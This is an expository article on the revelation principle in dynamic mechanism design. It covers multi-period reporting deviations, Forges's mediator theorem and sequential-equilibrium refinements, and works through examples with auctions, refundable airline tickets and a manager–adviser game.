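# The revelation principle in dynamic games with private types, and the problem of deviations across several periods

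## What the revelation principle says, and what changes when types evolve

The revelation principle is a theorem in mechanism design, the part of economics and game theory that studies how to write rules for people who know things the designer does not. For example, an auctioneer does not know what the bidders would pay, and a regulator does not know a firm's costs, so both have to rely on what the bidders or the firm choose to tell them. According to the theorem, anything a designer can bring about in equilibrium under some set of rules can also come about under rules where people simply report their private information and have no reason to lie. The designer therefore only has to search among rules of this kind, rather than every conceivable institution.

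In the textbook version of the revelation principle, each person reports their private information once. In many real arrangements, people keep receiving new private information. For example, an employee's productivity changes from year to year, and a customer learns what a product is worth to her by using it. People then report repeatedly and can coordinate lies across their reports. This makes it harder to check that they will tell the truth, but has much less effect on the principle itself.

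### One round of reports

An agent's *type* is what she privately knows, such as her value for a painting or her cost of building a road. A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns agents' messages into outcomes and payments. The messages can be anything, including sealed bids, raised hands, or answers to a rising price. *Mechanism Design w/ Money*, a set of lecture slides by Shah, gives a deliberately silly example in which a bidder with a value between 0 and 1 has to dive left or right. Truthfulness has no meaning there, but one can still ask what happens in equilibrium. In a *direct mechanism*, agents can only report their types. A direct mechanism is *incentive compatible* if no agent can gain by lying, whether once or several times, when the others are truthful. If each agent reports only once, checking this only requires comparing the truth with each possible false report.

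A first-price auction shows how the replacement works. Two bidders submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays her bid. Each bidder knows her own value, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose bidder 2 always bids half her value. Her bids are then spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, so a bid of b from bidder 1 wins with probability 2b. If bidder 1's value is v, her expected gain is 2b(v − b). The derivative, 2v − 4b, is zero at b = v/2, so bidder 1's best reply is also to bid half her value. By symmetry, it is an equilibrium for both bidders to do so. *Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, derives this equilibrium in the same way.

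Nobody in this auction bids her true value. Suppose the auctioneer instead asks each bidder for her value, halves whatever she reports, and enters the result as her bid in the old auction. The bidder with the higher report wins and pays half of what she reported. A bidder with value v who reports r wins with probability r and pays r/2 if she wins, so her expected payoff is r(v − r/2), which is largest at r = v. If her value is 0.8, reporting it truthfully yields 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, while reporting 0.6 yields 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and reporting 1 yields 1 × 0.3 = 0.30. For every pair of values, the winner and the price are the same as before, because the auctioneer now shades the bids as the bidders used to.

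The general proof works the same way. In the version given in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), an agent of type t sends a message m(t) in the equilibrium of the original mechanism. The designer builds a direct mechanism in which a report of t′ leads to the outcome that m(t′) would have produced. An agent of type t who reports t′ therefore gets what she could have had by sending m(t′), and in equilibrium she preferred to send m(t). In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), Myerson writes that "in a rational equilibrium, nobody can gain by lying to himself". The argument needs only that every lie in the new mechanism matches some deviation in the old one. Some deviations in the old mechanism may match no lie in the new one. For example, a bidder in the original auction could have bid 0.7, but no report between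 0 and 1 makes the auctioneer bid more than 0.5 for her.

Truth-telling in the new mechanism is only as robust as the equilibrium it came from. In the halving auction, truth-telling is best when a bidder weighs all the values her rival might have. It is not a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best against every possible report by the rival, and Kesselheim and Braun (2020), in *Algorithmic Game Theory*, set the proof as an exercise. For example, if a bidder with value 0.8 knew that her rival would report 0.2, she would report 0.21 and pay about 0.11 instead of 0.40. For a dominant-strategy result, the designer has to start from a mechanism with a dominant-strategy equilibrium. Brown University's *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025) gives an example in which the highest bidder wins and pays twice the second-highest bid. Bidding half one's value is best there whatever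 the others do. Once the auctioneer does the halving, the winner pays the second-highest value, so the new mechanism is the ordinary second-price auction. The revelation principle also does not rule out worse equilibria alongside the truthful one in a direct mechanism, a problem studied in a separate field called implementation theory.

The principle is useful mainly for proving negative results. In an example from Myerson's lecture, a seller values an object at $0 or $80 and a buyer values it at $20 or $100, with equal odds for each value. A natural plan is to trade whenever the buyer's value is higher, at the price halfway between the two values. This plan fails because a seller with value $0 gains by claiming $80. If he reports truthfully, he expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = $30. If he claims $80, he sells only to the $100 buyer, at $90, and expects 0.5 × 90 = $45.

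Myerson then considers plans that treat the two sides alike. The $0 seller and the $100 buyer are the eager types, and they always trade with each other at $50. When only one side is eager, they trade with probability q, and the eager side makes a profit of y. An eager trader expects 0.5qy + 25 from being honest and 0.5q(100 − y) from posing as reluctant, so honesty requires q ≤ 25/(50 − y). The reluctant side will not trade at a loss, so y is at most 20 and q is at most 5/6. By the revelation principle, the same limit on q applies to haggling, posted offers and any other procedure whose equilibrium has this symmetric form.

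In the same example, the plan with q = 5/6 works only if the two traders report separately. If the $0 seller learned that the buyer had reported $100 before making his own report, he would get $50 by reporting honestly but 5/6 × 80, or about $67, by claiming $80. An agent's incentive to report honestly therefore depends on what she knows when she reports, and in a mechanism that runs over many periods, that knowledge changes from one report to the next.

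Economists extended the revelation principle to many periods in about a dozen years. Leonid Hurwicz introduced incentive compatibility in 1972, and Allan Gibbard formulated the first revelation principle, for dominant strategies, in 1973. Several researchers then independently extended it to Bayesian equilibrium, where agents maximise their expected payoff given what they believe about others; Myerson's version appeared in 1979. In 1982 he added hidden actions and a *mediator*, a neutral party who collects reports privately and sends each player a private recommendation. A direct mechanism must then make it worthwhile for players to follow their recommendations as well as report honestly. In 1986, Forges established the principle for Nash equilibrium in games with many periods, in *An approach to communication equilibria*. Myerson (1986), in *Multistage Games with Communication*, also studied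 a stricter requirement, that no player should expect to gain by manipulation even after events that have probability zero. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021) remark in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* that later authors have often cited Myerson's paper and then restricted themselves to direct mechanisms "without quite claiming that this is without loss of generality".

### Types that arrive over time

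*Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Pavan, Segal and Toikka, 2014) presents a standard model. In every period, each agent observes a new type, sends a message, and receives an allocation and a payment. The probabilities of her later types can depend on her current type and on past allocations, as when someone learns her taste for a good by consuming it. In the direct version, she confidentially reports her current type each period and learns only her own allocation.

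Suppose a café buys beans from a roaster every month, and only the café's owner knows whether demand that month is high or low. The owner reports "high" or "low", and the roaster sets the delivery and the bill by a rule that can use every report so far. A false "low" in June can therefore change the terms offered in July.

The model also assumes *commitment*, which means the designer can bind itself in advance to how it will use later reports. The café owner who reports high demand in June needs to know that the roaster will not then change the rule that sets July's prices.

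In the one-round auction, a strategy was a report for each value. Over several periods, the agent needs a *reporting strategy*, a plan for what to report after each history of her true types, her past reports and the outcomes so far. Yoon (2021), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, writes out the two-period case. The first report, σ₁(θ₁), depends only on the first type. The second is σ₂(θ₁, θ̂₁, a₁, θ₂), where θ₁ is the true first type, θ̂₁ is the type she reported, a₁ is the action that followed and θ₂ is the new type. The true and reported first types differ only if she lied. Both appear because the report determines the terms she now faces, while the true type can affect what she wants and what she expects to happen next.

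The number of these plans grows very fast with the number of months. With one café and no randomness in the roaster's rule, the reports determine the outcomes, and the owner's plan determines her past reports from the history of true demand. A plan therefore only needs to specify one report, "high" or "low", for each history of true demand. One month has two histories and 2² = 4 plans. Two months have 2 + 4 = 6 histories and 2⁶ = 64 plans. T months have 2^(T+1) − 2 histories and 2^(2^(T+1) − 2) plans, exactly one of which is truthful after every history.

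A *single misreport* is a deviation in which the agent lies in one period and is truthful in all others. With two types, only one false report is possible at each history, so there is one such deviation to check per history. A *multi-period deviation* is a plan in which the agent lies or disobeys a recommendation in two or more periods.

| Months | Single misreports to check | Reporting plans | Plans if the owner knew all months' demand at the start |
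|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 64 | 256 |
| 3 | 14 | 16,384 | 16,777,216 |
| 4 | 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

Pavan and colleagues point out that an agent who must report each piece of information before learning the next has fewer possible deviations than one who holds the same information all at once, so a designer can implement more. The last column shows this comparison. Over three months, the owner has 16,384 plans. An owner who could see all three months ahead would choose one of eight report sequences for each of eight demand sequences, which gives 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, plans.

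Still, the 14 single misreports are a tiny part of the 16,383 ways to depart from the truth over three months. Some of the rest can safely be ignored. If the owner plans to lie in July whether June was good or bad, only one of those lies can happen, and her gain is the average of the two separate gains, weighted by their probabilities. But a lie in June changes the terms she faces when she reports in July, so a July lie that would lose her money after an honest June may make her money after a dishonest one. The gain from lying in both months therefore cannot be worked out from the gain from each lie alone.

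Pavan and colleagues call a strategy *on-path truthful* if the agent reports her current type truthfully whenever all her earlier reports were truthful. The definition doesn't restrict what she does after a lie. A *strongly truthful* strategy is truthful in every period, even after earlier lies. Suppose the café owner plans to report honestly in June. If she does, she plans to report honestly in July too, but if her June report is false, she plans to say "low" in July whatever her type. Her plan is on-path truthful but not strongly truthful. An observer couldn't distinguish it from a strongly truthful plan, because she never lies in June and so never uses the part of her plan that differs.

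The single-misreport test compares truthful reporting with a June lie followed by an honest report in July. If the owner would do better to lie again in July, the test understates what she can gain by lying in June.

### Replacing and checking

A designer can confuse two different questions here. The first is whether, for an outcome that some mechanism produces in equilibrium, there is a truthful direct mechanism that produces the same outcome. The second is whether a designer can establish that a given direct mechanism is incentive compatible by checking only single misreports.

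The simulation argument bears on replacement, and it does not count lies. Suppose the roaster and the café start with some complicated contract and an equilibrium of it, and the roaster then offers to play the owner's equilibrium strategy for her on the basis of her reports. If she says "low" in June and again in July, both falsely, the roaster will act for her as an owner with two low months would have acted. She could have acted that way herself under the old contract. The equilibrium had already ruled out every deviation of that sort as unprofitable, the long ones along with the short ones, so the direct mechanism inherits protection against multi-period deviations without anyone having to test for them. (Forges's result makes this general for Nash equilibrium.)

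Checking becomes a problem when the designer starts with a candidate direct mechanism that solves some optimisation problem but is not derived from a known equilibrium. Suppose the roaster's candidate rule fines the owner whenever her July report fails to fit her June report. The fine may deter a lie in either month alone but leave a matching pair of lies profitable. In that case, the candidate passes the single-misreport test but is not incentive compatible. The test can therefore miss profitable deviations, but this is no evidence that some other contract has an equilibrium outcome that truthful reporting cannot reproduce. Replacing a contract with a truthful direct mechanism does fail in some settings, because of the choice of equilibrium concept, weak commitment, or limits on what an agent can report.

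How easily the incentive constraints can be stated is a separate matter from which outcomes direct mechanisms can implement, as a contrast in a footnote by Sugaya and Wolitzky shows. Myerson required honesty only from players who had not yet lied, and dealt directly with deviations over several periods. Robert Townsend, in a 1988 paper, required players to be honest even if they had lied before, and let them report their entire history afresh every period, which gave them the chance to confess. He did this to write the incentive constraints in terms of one-shot deviations. These richer reports make the constraints easier to state, but Sugaya and Wolitzky find that they do not enlarge the set of outcomes a designer can implement.

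Pavan and colleagues can restrict attention to strongly truthful equilibria, and so to one-shot deviations, in *Markov environments*, where, given past outcomes, an agent's past types affect her future payoffs and future types only through her current type. Outside those environments, they note, this restriction can exclude some mechanisms, because a mechanism can have an on-path truthful equilibrium but no strongly truthful one.

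## Replacing a dynamic mechanism with a direct, truthful one

To replace an existing mechanism with a truthful direct mechanism, a designer needs commitment and a Nash equilibrium of the existing mechanism, which is a set of strategies, one per player, such that nobody can gain by changing only her own. The environment doesn't have to be Markov, although incentives are easier to check when it is. The method is always the same, and it is easiest to follow in a contract whose customers never report anything.

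In *Sequential Screening*, Courty and Li (1998) study a seller whose customers book early, when they know only how likely they are to want a trip, and learn later what it is worth to them. The seller can offer a menu of refund contracts, each with an advance payment and a refund for customers who do not travel. A customer reveals what she expects when she picks a contract, and what she has since learned when she travels or claims the refund.

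Suppose a trip will turn out to be worth either 50 or 70 to a leisure traveller and either 0 or 120 to a business traveller, with both values equally likely in each case. An airline offers a non-refundable ticket at 60 and another at 78 with a refund of 40. Both kinds of traveller expect the trip to be worth 60, so either would expect to gain zero from the non-refundable ticket. A leisure traveller would never claim the refund, because the trip is worth at least 50 to her, so she would expect to lose 18 on the refundable ticket. A business traveller with that ticket claims the refund half the time and loses 38. Otherwise she travels and gains 42, so she expects to gain 2. In equilibrium, leisure travellers buy the non-refundable ticket and business travellers buy the refundable one.

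If the two kinds are equally common, the airline takes in 59 per traveller on average. If it waited until travellers knew their values and then charged everyone the same price, it could take in at most 37.50. (Selling only the ticket at 60 would bring in slightly more than the menu. The second ticket is there to give the example a second report.)

### A personal mediator for each player

Suppose each traveller hires a travel agent and writes the agent's instructions. She says whether she is travelling for leisure or business, and the agent buys the ticket she would have bought herself. Later she says what the trip is worth to her, and the agent keeps the ticket or claims the refund. Because she wrote the instructions, she has no reason to mislead the agent. If the airline now runs the agency with the same instructions, the same people fly at the same prices as before.

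Sugaya and Wolitzky use this idea to explain Forges's 1986 theorem. In general there are several players, who may also take actions that nobody else sees. Each player gets a *personal mediator*, who talks to the central mediator on her behalf and then tells her what to do. Merging the personal mediators with the central one produces a single mediator, who does the following in every period:

1. It collects from each player, in confidence, a report of her new type and her latest action.
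2. For each player, it draws the message that her old equilibrium strategy would have sent if her reports so far were true.
3. It feeds these messages into the old mechanism and notes the reply that each player would have received.
4. For each player, it draws the action that her old strategy would have taken after that reply, and recommends the action to her in private.

The mediator keeps a record of the imagined messages and replies, since the old strategies may depend on them later. If all players are honest and obedient, every imagined message, reply and action has the same probability as in the old mechanism. This holds in the first period and, given what happened earlier, in each later period, so all outcomes have the same probabilities too.

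It remains to show that no player gains by deviating. Take any plan D that a player might follow in the new mechanism, with as many lies and disobeyed recommendations as she likes. In the old mechanism, she could have produced the same outcomes with the following plan, D′. In each period she works out what D would have her report, and sends the message that her old strategy would have sent if that report were true. When the reply arrives, she works out which action her old strategy would have taken next. She treats that action as a recommendation and responds to it as D would have her respond. If U is her expected payoff, then:

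U_old(D′) = U_new(D)

U_old(equilibrium) = U_new(honesty and obedience)

If D did better than honesty and obedience in the new mechanism, D′ would do better than her equilibrium strategy in the old one. That is impossible, because the old strategies were a Nash equilibrium.

D is a complete plan for all periods, so the proof covers multi-period deviations in the same step as single misreports. The proof also places no restriction on how types evolve. They can be correlated across players and depend on everything that has happened so far.

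Sugaya and Wolitzky describe Forges's own proof and the later ones they know of as convincing but informal, and they write the argument out in full for games with finitely many periods, types and actions. The result holds for Nash equilibrium but can fail for sequential equilibrium, which also requires players to act optimally after events that should not happen in equilibrium. Because Nash equilibrium lacks this requirement, the theorem only guarantees a mechanism that is on-path truthful.

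### Checking every plan in the ticket example

In the direct version of the menu, a traveller first reports "leisure" or "business" and later reports a value of 0, 50, 70 or 120. The airline then applies these rules:

| First report | Second report | Trip | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure | Any | Yes | 60 |
| Business | 0 | No | 38 |
| Business | 50 or 70 | Yes | 78 |
| Business | 120 | Yes | 78 |

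A traveller of either kind has two possible first reports, and then four possible second reports for each of her two possible values. That makes 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 plans, but many of them come to the same thing. After "leisure", the second report makes no difference. After "business", all that matters is whether each value leads to a trip at 78 or to staying at home for 38. Five cases are left for each kind of traveller:

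| Plan | Leisure traveller's expected gain | Business traveller's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Report "leisure" | **60 − 60 = 0** | 60 − 60 = 0 |
| Report "business", travel at both values | 60 − 78 = −18 | 60 − 78 = −18 |
| Report "business", travel only at the higher value | (−38 − 8)/2 = −23 | **(−38 + 42)/2 = 2** |
| Report "business", travel only at the lower value | (−28 − 38)/2 = −33 | (−78 − 38)/2 = −58 |
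| Report "business", never travel | −38 | −38 |

The figures in bold are the payoffs from truthful reporting, and each is the highest in its column. The direct mechanism is therefore incentive compatible, as expected from the proof.

No real business traveller values the trip at 50, so the old equilibrium gives the airline nothing to copy when someone who reported "business" then reports 50. That person could be a leisure traveller who lied at first and is now being honest. The table has her travel, because she would choose to if she held a refundable ticket and valued the trip at 50, but the proof does not depend on this choice. Sugaya and Wolitzky let the mediator respond to an impossible series of reports by picking any of the old messages, even at random. Here, the old messages are keeping the ticket and claiming the refund. A leisure traveller with a refundable ticket could already do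 either, and she was still better off not buying that ticket.

Suppose the airline instead treats reports of 50 and 70 from "business" travellers as refund claims. A leisure traveller who lies at first and is honest afterwards then loses 38. If she lies again and reports 120, she travels and loses only 18 on average. Honesty from the start still gives her zero, so the mechanism is still incentive compatible. But it is no longer strongly truthful, and a designer who checked only the single misreport would overstate her loss from the first lie.

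The airline is not free to choose outcomes that the old menu never offered. If it responded to "business, 50" with a free trip, for example, a leisure traveller could gain 60 on average by making those two reports. Courty and Li avoid the question by assuming that every type of customer can have every value. Researchers can also skip the menu and start with the two reports, as *Screening Frontiers* (2026) does for Courty and Li's problem, citing the revelation principle. There, the seller chooses a probability of delivery q(t, θ) and a payment p(t, θ) for each early type t and later value θ.

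The direct mechanism also keeps the old contract's rules about quitting. A leisure traveller who paid 60 for a trip that turns out to be worth 50 to her would like her money back. Courty and Li point out that if customers could learn their values and then refuse any contract that left them worse off, no advance payment could exceed its refund. A menu of refund contracts would then earn the seller no more than waiting and charging a single price.

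### What players report and what they see

The mediator remembers earlier reports, so each player only has to report what is new. If players take no hidden actions, as in the ticket example, they report only their new types. Asking for past types again can simplify the checks, but the replacement does not require it.

If players do take hidden actions, each report also includes the player's latest action. Suppose an employee privately decides how hard to train in June, and her training affects her productivity in July. In July, the mediator asks how productive she is and how hard she trained. If she followed the recommendation for June, her answer about training adds nothing, since the mediator already knows what it recommended. For Nash equilibrium, the mediator could assume that she obeyed, because the matching argument still works. Asking about training matters more under stricter equilibrium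 concepts, where an employee who disobeyed may need a way to say so.

Players also see less in the new mechanism. A player used to see the replies to her messages, but now she sees only her recommendation or her own allocation. This helps the designer because any plan a player can follow with less information she could also follow with more, so hiding information removes some plans and adds none. Likewise, in Myerson's trading example, the designer benefited because the seller did not hear the buyer's report first.

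Doval and Smolin (2026), in *Calibrated Mechanism Design*, give an example of a mechanism that depends on secrecy. A buyer values a good at either 1/2 or 1. Demand is equally likely to be low or high, and only the seller knows which. The buyer's value is 1 with probability 1/3 if demand is low and 2/3 if it is high. The seller gives the good away when demand is low and charges 3/2 when it is high.

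A buyer with value 1 believes that demand is high with probability 2/3, so she expects to pay 1. A buyer with value 1/2 puts the probability at 1/3 and expects to pay 1/2. Both expect to break even, so they are willing to take part. Now suppose the seller uses the same rule again and demand hasn't changed. A buyer who paid 3/2 the first time knows she will have to pay 3/2 again, so she leaves. She would have stayed if she could not see her allocation or her payment. A designer can usually hide other players' reports from her, but her own payment is harder to hide.

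### Equilibria that the replacement leaves open

As with a single round of reports, the new mechanism may have other equilibria besides the truthful one. Even in the ticket example, a leisure traveller is indifferent between buying the first ticket and staying at home. The airline can remove this indifference by cutting the price to 59. A business traveller would then gain 1 from that ticket, still less than the 2 she gets from her own. With several players, the other equilibria can be harder to remove, because one player's lie can make lying worthwhile for another.

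In *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, Whitmeyer (2026) constructs an example with two agents, each equally likely to be type 0 or type 1. The outcome is the pair of reports. Each agent gets 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. With numbers that fit Whitmeyer's formula, the designer gets 10 if both tell the truth, 6 if both lie and 4 if only one lies. Both telling the truth is an equilibrium, and so is both lying. In another equilibrium, each agent lies half the time, and the designer's expected payoff is (10 + 6 + 4 + 4)/4 = 6.

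The designer can be sure of getting 10 if she adds a third message. Whitmeyer sets the payoffs so that sending this message is always better than lying, and telling the truth is better than sending it once nobody lies. The only equilibrium left is the truthful one. A direct mechanism can reproduce this equilibrium only by returning to the original two-report game, where both agents might lie. To get 10 for certain, the designer needs the outcome to match the agents' types exactly, so she needs both reports to identify the types and can't use either as the third message.

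Whitmeyer then considers designers who judge a mechanism by the set of payoffs they might get from its equilibria, whether they focus on the worst equilibrium, the best one or something in between. Subject to a continuity condition, direct mechanisms are good enough in every setting only if the designer assumes that her favourite equilibrium will be played. Whitmeyer therefore calls the revelation principle a "principle of optimism".

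The requirement is stricter if the agents know how likely each type is and the designer does not. A mechanism that makes honesty the best strategy under one distribution of types may not do so under another. If at least two agents each have two or more types, the principle can hold in every setting only if the designer also knows the distribution.

In some settings, payments can remove the need to assume that agents will play the truthful equilibrium. Suppose that types are independent, agents care only about their own type, and money simply adds to or subtracts from each agent's payoff. If the designer can choose any payments, she can get arbitrarily close to the payoff from any equilibrium of any mechanism by using a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is truthful. Whitmeyer changes the payments so that, if the others are honest, each report gives an agent the same expected payment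 as before. The changes affect incentives only when others lie, and they rule out the untruthful equilibria.

In Whitmeyer's model, all agents send a single message at the same time. One-round mechanisms are a special case of dynamic ones, so the need for optimism carries over to games with many periods. The result on payments does not automatically carry over, because agents in a longer game could change their later reports based on what they had already paid.

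### Hidden actions and whole private histories

Forges's theorem allows hidden actions and correlated types, but only for Nash equilibrium, and Sugaya and Wolitzky's proof is for finite games. Tian (2026), in *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions*, proves a dynamic revelation principle for a stricter equilibrium concept and a wider range of settings. Types can be continuous, the relationship can last forever, and hidden actions can affect what agents learn later. For example, a firm that secretly skips a product test will know less when it makes its next report.

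In Tian's direct mechanisms, each agent reports her whole private history in every period, including all her types, signals and past actions. The designer publicly announces the recommended allocation and the payments, so agents see more than they would under the private recommendations of the personal-mediator proof. Tian requires that no agent can gain at any point by changing her future reports and actions together, whether she is about to report or has just heard the recommendation. Agents must also update their beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

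The theorem states that some mechanism implements a plan of recommended actions in such an equilibrium if and only if a direct mechanism implements it truthfully. As in the earlier proof, the designer works out which messages the players would have sent under their old strategies, given the histories they report. Each plan for lying then corresponds to a plan for sending different messages in the old mechanism while taking the same real actions.

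Tian makes two sets of assumptions. The first is fairly technical:

- Expected payoffs are finite.
- Agents always have a best action available.
- If the game never ends, payoffs in the distant future have a negligible effect on the total.

The second condition is more demanding. For every equilibrium the designer might want to replace, some beliefs in the direct mechanism must make the two mechanisms match. From any pair of corresponding histories, a deviation in the direct mechanism must lead to the same probabilities of real outcomes as the corresponding deviation in the old one.

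The theorem relies heavily on this second assumption. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a similar match between deviations but need it only from the start of the game, whereas Tian needs it after every history and assumes it. Tian gives sufficient conditions for the assumption. One is that, given past allocations and disclosures, new information depends on earlier states and types only through the most recent ones. The others require beliefs, allocations, disclosures and actual actions to match across the two mechanisms, and to keep matching from one period to the next. Matching recommendations are not enough, because agents who act differently may later learn different things. Anyone applying the theorem therefore has to check these conditions, or the assumption itself, in their setting.

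### When the designer must reuse the same rule

The replacement can also fail if the designer has to use the same rule in every period. Doval and Smolin explain that an agent facing a fixed rule may change her behaviour as she learns how it works. For example, a buyer with the same value in week 1 and week 10 might send different messages, because in week 1 she was still experimenting. A direct mechanism that copied her strategy would have to treat the same report differently in those two weeks, so it would no longer be a fixed rule. If the rule can depend on past reports and allocations, the revelation principle applies again, and the designer loses nothing by asking for truthful reports.

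Doval and Smolin work out what a designer can achieve in the long run with rules of this second kind. They consider a single, infinitely patient agent whose type is drawn afresh each period, independently of what the designer knows. The designer can compare how often the agent reports each type with how often that type should occur, and punish the agent if the two don't match. The designer then only has to guard against *undetectable deviations*, ways of lying that leave these frequencies unchanged.

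Suppose a good is worth either 1 or 3 to the agent in each period, with equal odds, and she gets it for free whenever she reports 3. If this happened only once, she would report 3 whatever its value. Over many periods, always reporting 3 would give her an average of 2 per period, compared with 1.5 for honesty, but the designer would notice that she reported 3 too often. To avoid detection, she has to balance every false report of 3 with a false report of 1. With each such pair of lies, she gains a good worth 1 and loses one worth 3, so she does better by being honest.

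In general, the designer can achieve exactly those long-run outcomes that she could achieve in two stages, first telling the agent something about her own private information and then allocating according to the agent's report and what she has disclosed. The agent must have no profitable undetectable deviation and must be willing to take part on average across her types. These conditions are weaker than those for a fixed rule, where honesty and participation must be worthwhile for each type separately. However, if the designer can also charge payments, a fixed rule can achieve any allocation of goods that rules depending on the past can.

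## Choosing the equilibrium concept

Forges's theorem is about Nash equilibrium. In a game with several periods, a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that nobody would carry out. Suppose a landlord tells a tenant that he will demolish the building if she complains about the heating. She believes him and keeps quiet, so he never has to act on the threat. Neither could gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the landlord would not demolish the building if she did complain.

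Economists who study dynamic games therefore usually want a stricter concept, such as sequential equilibrium. This rules out some outcomes that looked attainable to a designer, because they relied on empty threats. For some of the remaining outcomes, a mechanism based on honest reports and obedient actions is no longer enough.

### An empty threat made through a mediator

Gerardi and Myerson (2005), in *Sequential Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Communication*, give an example that can be read as a game between a manager and her adviser. The manager chooses project a, b or c, and the adviser only provides information. The manager is either flexible or rigid, and the adviser is either bullish or bearish. A rigid manager never has a bearish adviser, and the other three combinations are equally likely. Each cell of the table lists the manager's payoff first.

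| Manager and adviser | Project a | Project b | Project c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible and bullish | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Flexible and bearish | 0, 0 | −1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Rigid and bullish | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

A mediator asks both players for their types and recommends the manager's best project: *a* for flexible and bullish, *c* for flexible and bearish, and *b* for rigid and bullish. The manager then always gets a payoff of 1. The mediator also needs a response to the reports "rigid" and "bearish", which cannot both be true, so it recommends project *a*.

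That last rule keeps a bullish adviser honest. He thinks the manager is equally likely to be flexible or rigid, so honesty gives him (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. If he claims to be bearish, a flexible manager chooses c and a rigid one is advised to choose a. If both obey, he gets (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, so he gains nothing by lying.

But a rigid manager would not obey. She knows her adviser must be bullish, so a would give her −1 and b would give her 1. Once the adviser realises that she will choose b, lying gives him (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, so the plan fails. Gerardi and Myerson show that if the manager always acts sensibly, communication cannot help her. A flexible manager then has to choose without knowing her adviser's type, and the manager's average payoff falls from 1 to 2/3.

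The revelation principle still holds in this example, because no other mechanism can do better than a direct one. The stricter concept rules out the outcome itself. The problem also depends on one pair of types being impossible. If every combination of types could occur, an honest player would have no reason to find any recommendation surprising, and the Nash version would be good enough. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026), which studies a single round of reports and recommendations, still uses the Nash version.

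### What players believe after a surprise

David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced *sequential equilibrium* in 1982 to rule out empty threats. Each player must act optimally at every point she might reach, given her beliefs there, even if she would never reach that point in equilibrium. Bayes' rule alone cannot supply her beliefs at such a point, because it would mean dividing by a probability of zero. Kreps and Wilson therefore assume that every player makes every possible mistake (a *tremble*) with some small probability, apply Bayes' rule, and then let those probabilities go to zero.

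Suppose a player sees something that only two mistakes could explain, one with probability 1/k and the other with probability 1/k². By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first explanation is k/(k + 1), which is 10/11 for k = 10 and 1000/1001 for k = 1000. As k grows, the probability of each mistake approaches zero, but the player's belief that the first one happened approaches certainty.

Anyone constructing a sequential equilibrium can choose how fast each tremble vanishes, and so has some control over beliefs. This control is limited because trembles at different points must be independent and cannot depend on facts that whoever trembles does not know. Sugaya and Wolitzky allow the mediator to tremble too, on the same terms as the players.

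### When honesty and obedience are not enough

Their opening example has two players and a mediator, and it runs as follows:

1. Player 1 secretly chooses A, B or C.
2. Player 1 privately sees a signal, n or p, with equal odds. The mediator then chooses A or B.
3. The mediator and Player 2 learn whether the mediator's choice matched Player 1's. Player 2 then chooses P, to punish Player 1, or N, not to punish her.

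Player 1 gets 1 if the two choices differ. She loses 1 if Player 2 punishes her and 3 if she chose C. Since C gives her at most −2 and the other two actions give her at least −1, C is strictly dominated. Player 2 loses 1 if he punishes her, unless she chose C and saw p, in which case he loses nothing. He never gains by punishing, so he is willing to do it only if he is certain that she chose C and saw p.

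The designer wants Player 1 and the mediator to both choose A half the time and both choose B the other half, with Player 2 never punishing (N). In symbols, the target is ½(A, A, N) + ½(B, B, N), where each triple lists the choices of Player 1, the mediator and Player 2 in that order.

A Nash equilibrium can do this. The mediator tosses a coin, recommends A or B to Player 1 and makes the same choice itself. If the two choices differ, it recommends that Player 2 punish Player 1. Player 1 gets 0 by obeying. If she switches to the other letter, she still gets 0, because she gains 1 from the mismatch and loses 1 from the punishment. If she plays C, she gets −3. Player 2 is willing to obey because he never has to punish when Player 1 obeys.

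The designer needs the punishment. If Player 2 never punished, Player 1 could toss her own coin between A and B, mismatch the mediator half the time and get an expected payoff of 1/2.

In a sequential equilibrium, Player 2 has to be willing to punish when the choices differ and the mediator asks him to. If Player 1 must be honest and obedient, he can never be sure enough:

- The mediator cannot recommend C, even as a tremble, because an obedient Player 1 would have to follow the recommendation and C is always bad for her.
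- She can therefore choose C only by her own mistake, after a recommendation of A or B. She has disobeyed but has not yet lied, so the mechanism still requires her to report honestly what she chose and which signal she saw.
- C always causes a mismatch, so all she now cares about is avoiding punishment. If a report of n led to punishment less often than a report of p, she would report n whatever she had seen, and the other way round. She is honest only if both reports lead to punishment equally often.
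- The signals are equally likely, so when Player 2 hears a recommendation to punish after C, n is as likely as p.

Player 2 therefore assigns probability at most 1/2 to (C, p). The probability may be lower, since Player 1 might instead have picked the wrong one of A and B. Even at 1/2, punishing would lower Player 2's expected payoff by 1/2, so he refuses. The mediator cannot solve this by never punishing a player who reports C, because Player 1 could then mix A and B and always claim to have chosen C.

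### A promise to ignore the reports

Sugaya and Wolitzky solve this by letting the mediator send Player 1 one more message, a "free pass", which means that the mediator will almost certainly recommend no punishment, whatever she reports. She then has no reason to lie, and her honest report can be useful on the rare occasions when the mediator acts on it.

The trembles have the following probabilities:

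- The mediator sends the free pass with probability 1/k, and then chooses A or B at random.
- After a free pass, Player 1 also chooses A or B at random, but chooses C by mistake with probability 1/k.
- The mediator then ignores her report with probability 1 − 1/k. With probability 1/k, it recommends punishment if she reported C and p.
- After an ordinary recommendation of A or B, Player 1 makes each of the two possible mistakes with probability only 1/k⁴.

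Suppose the choices differ and the mediator asks Player 2 to punish. One explanation is that Player 1 disobeyed an ordinary recommendation, which has a probability of about 2/k⁴. The other is that she received a free pass, chose C, saw p and reported it, and the mediator listened. This has a probability of 1/k × 1/k × 1/2 × 1/k = 1/(2k³).

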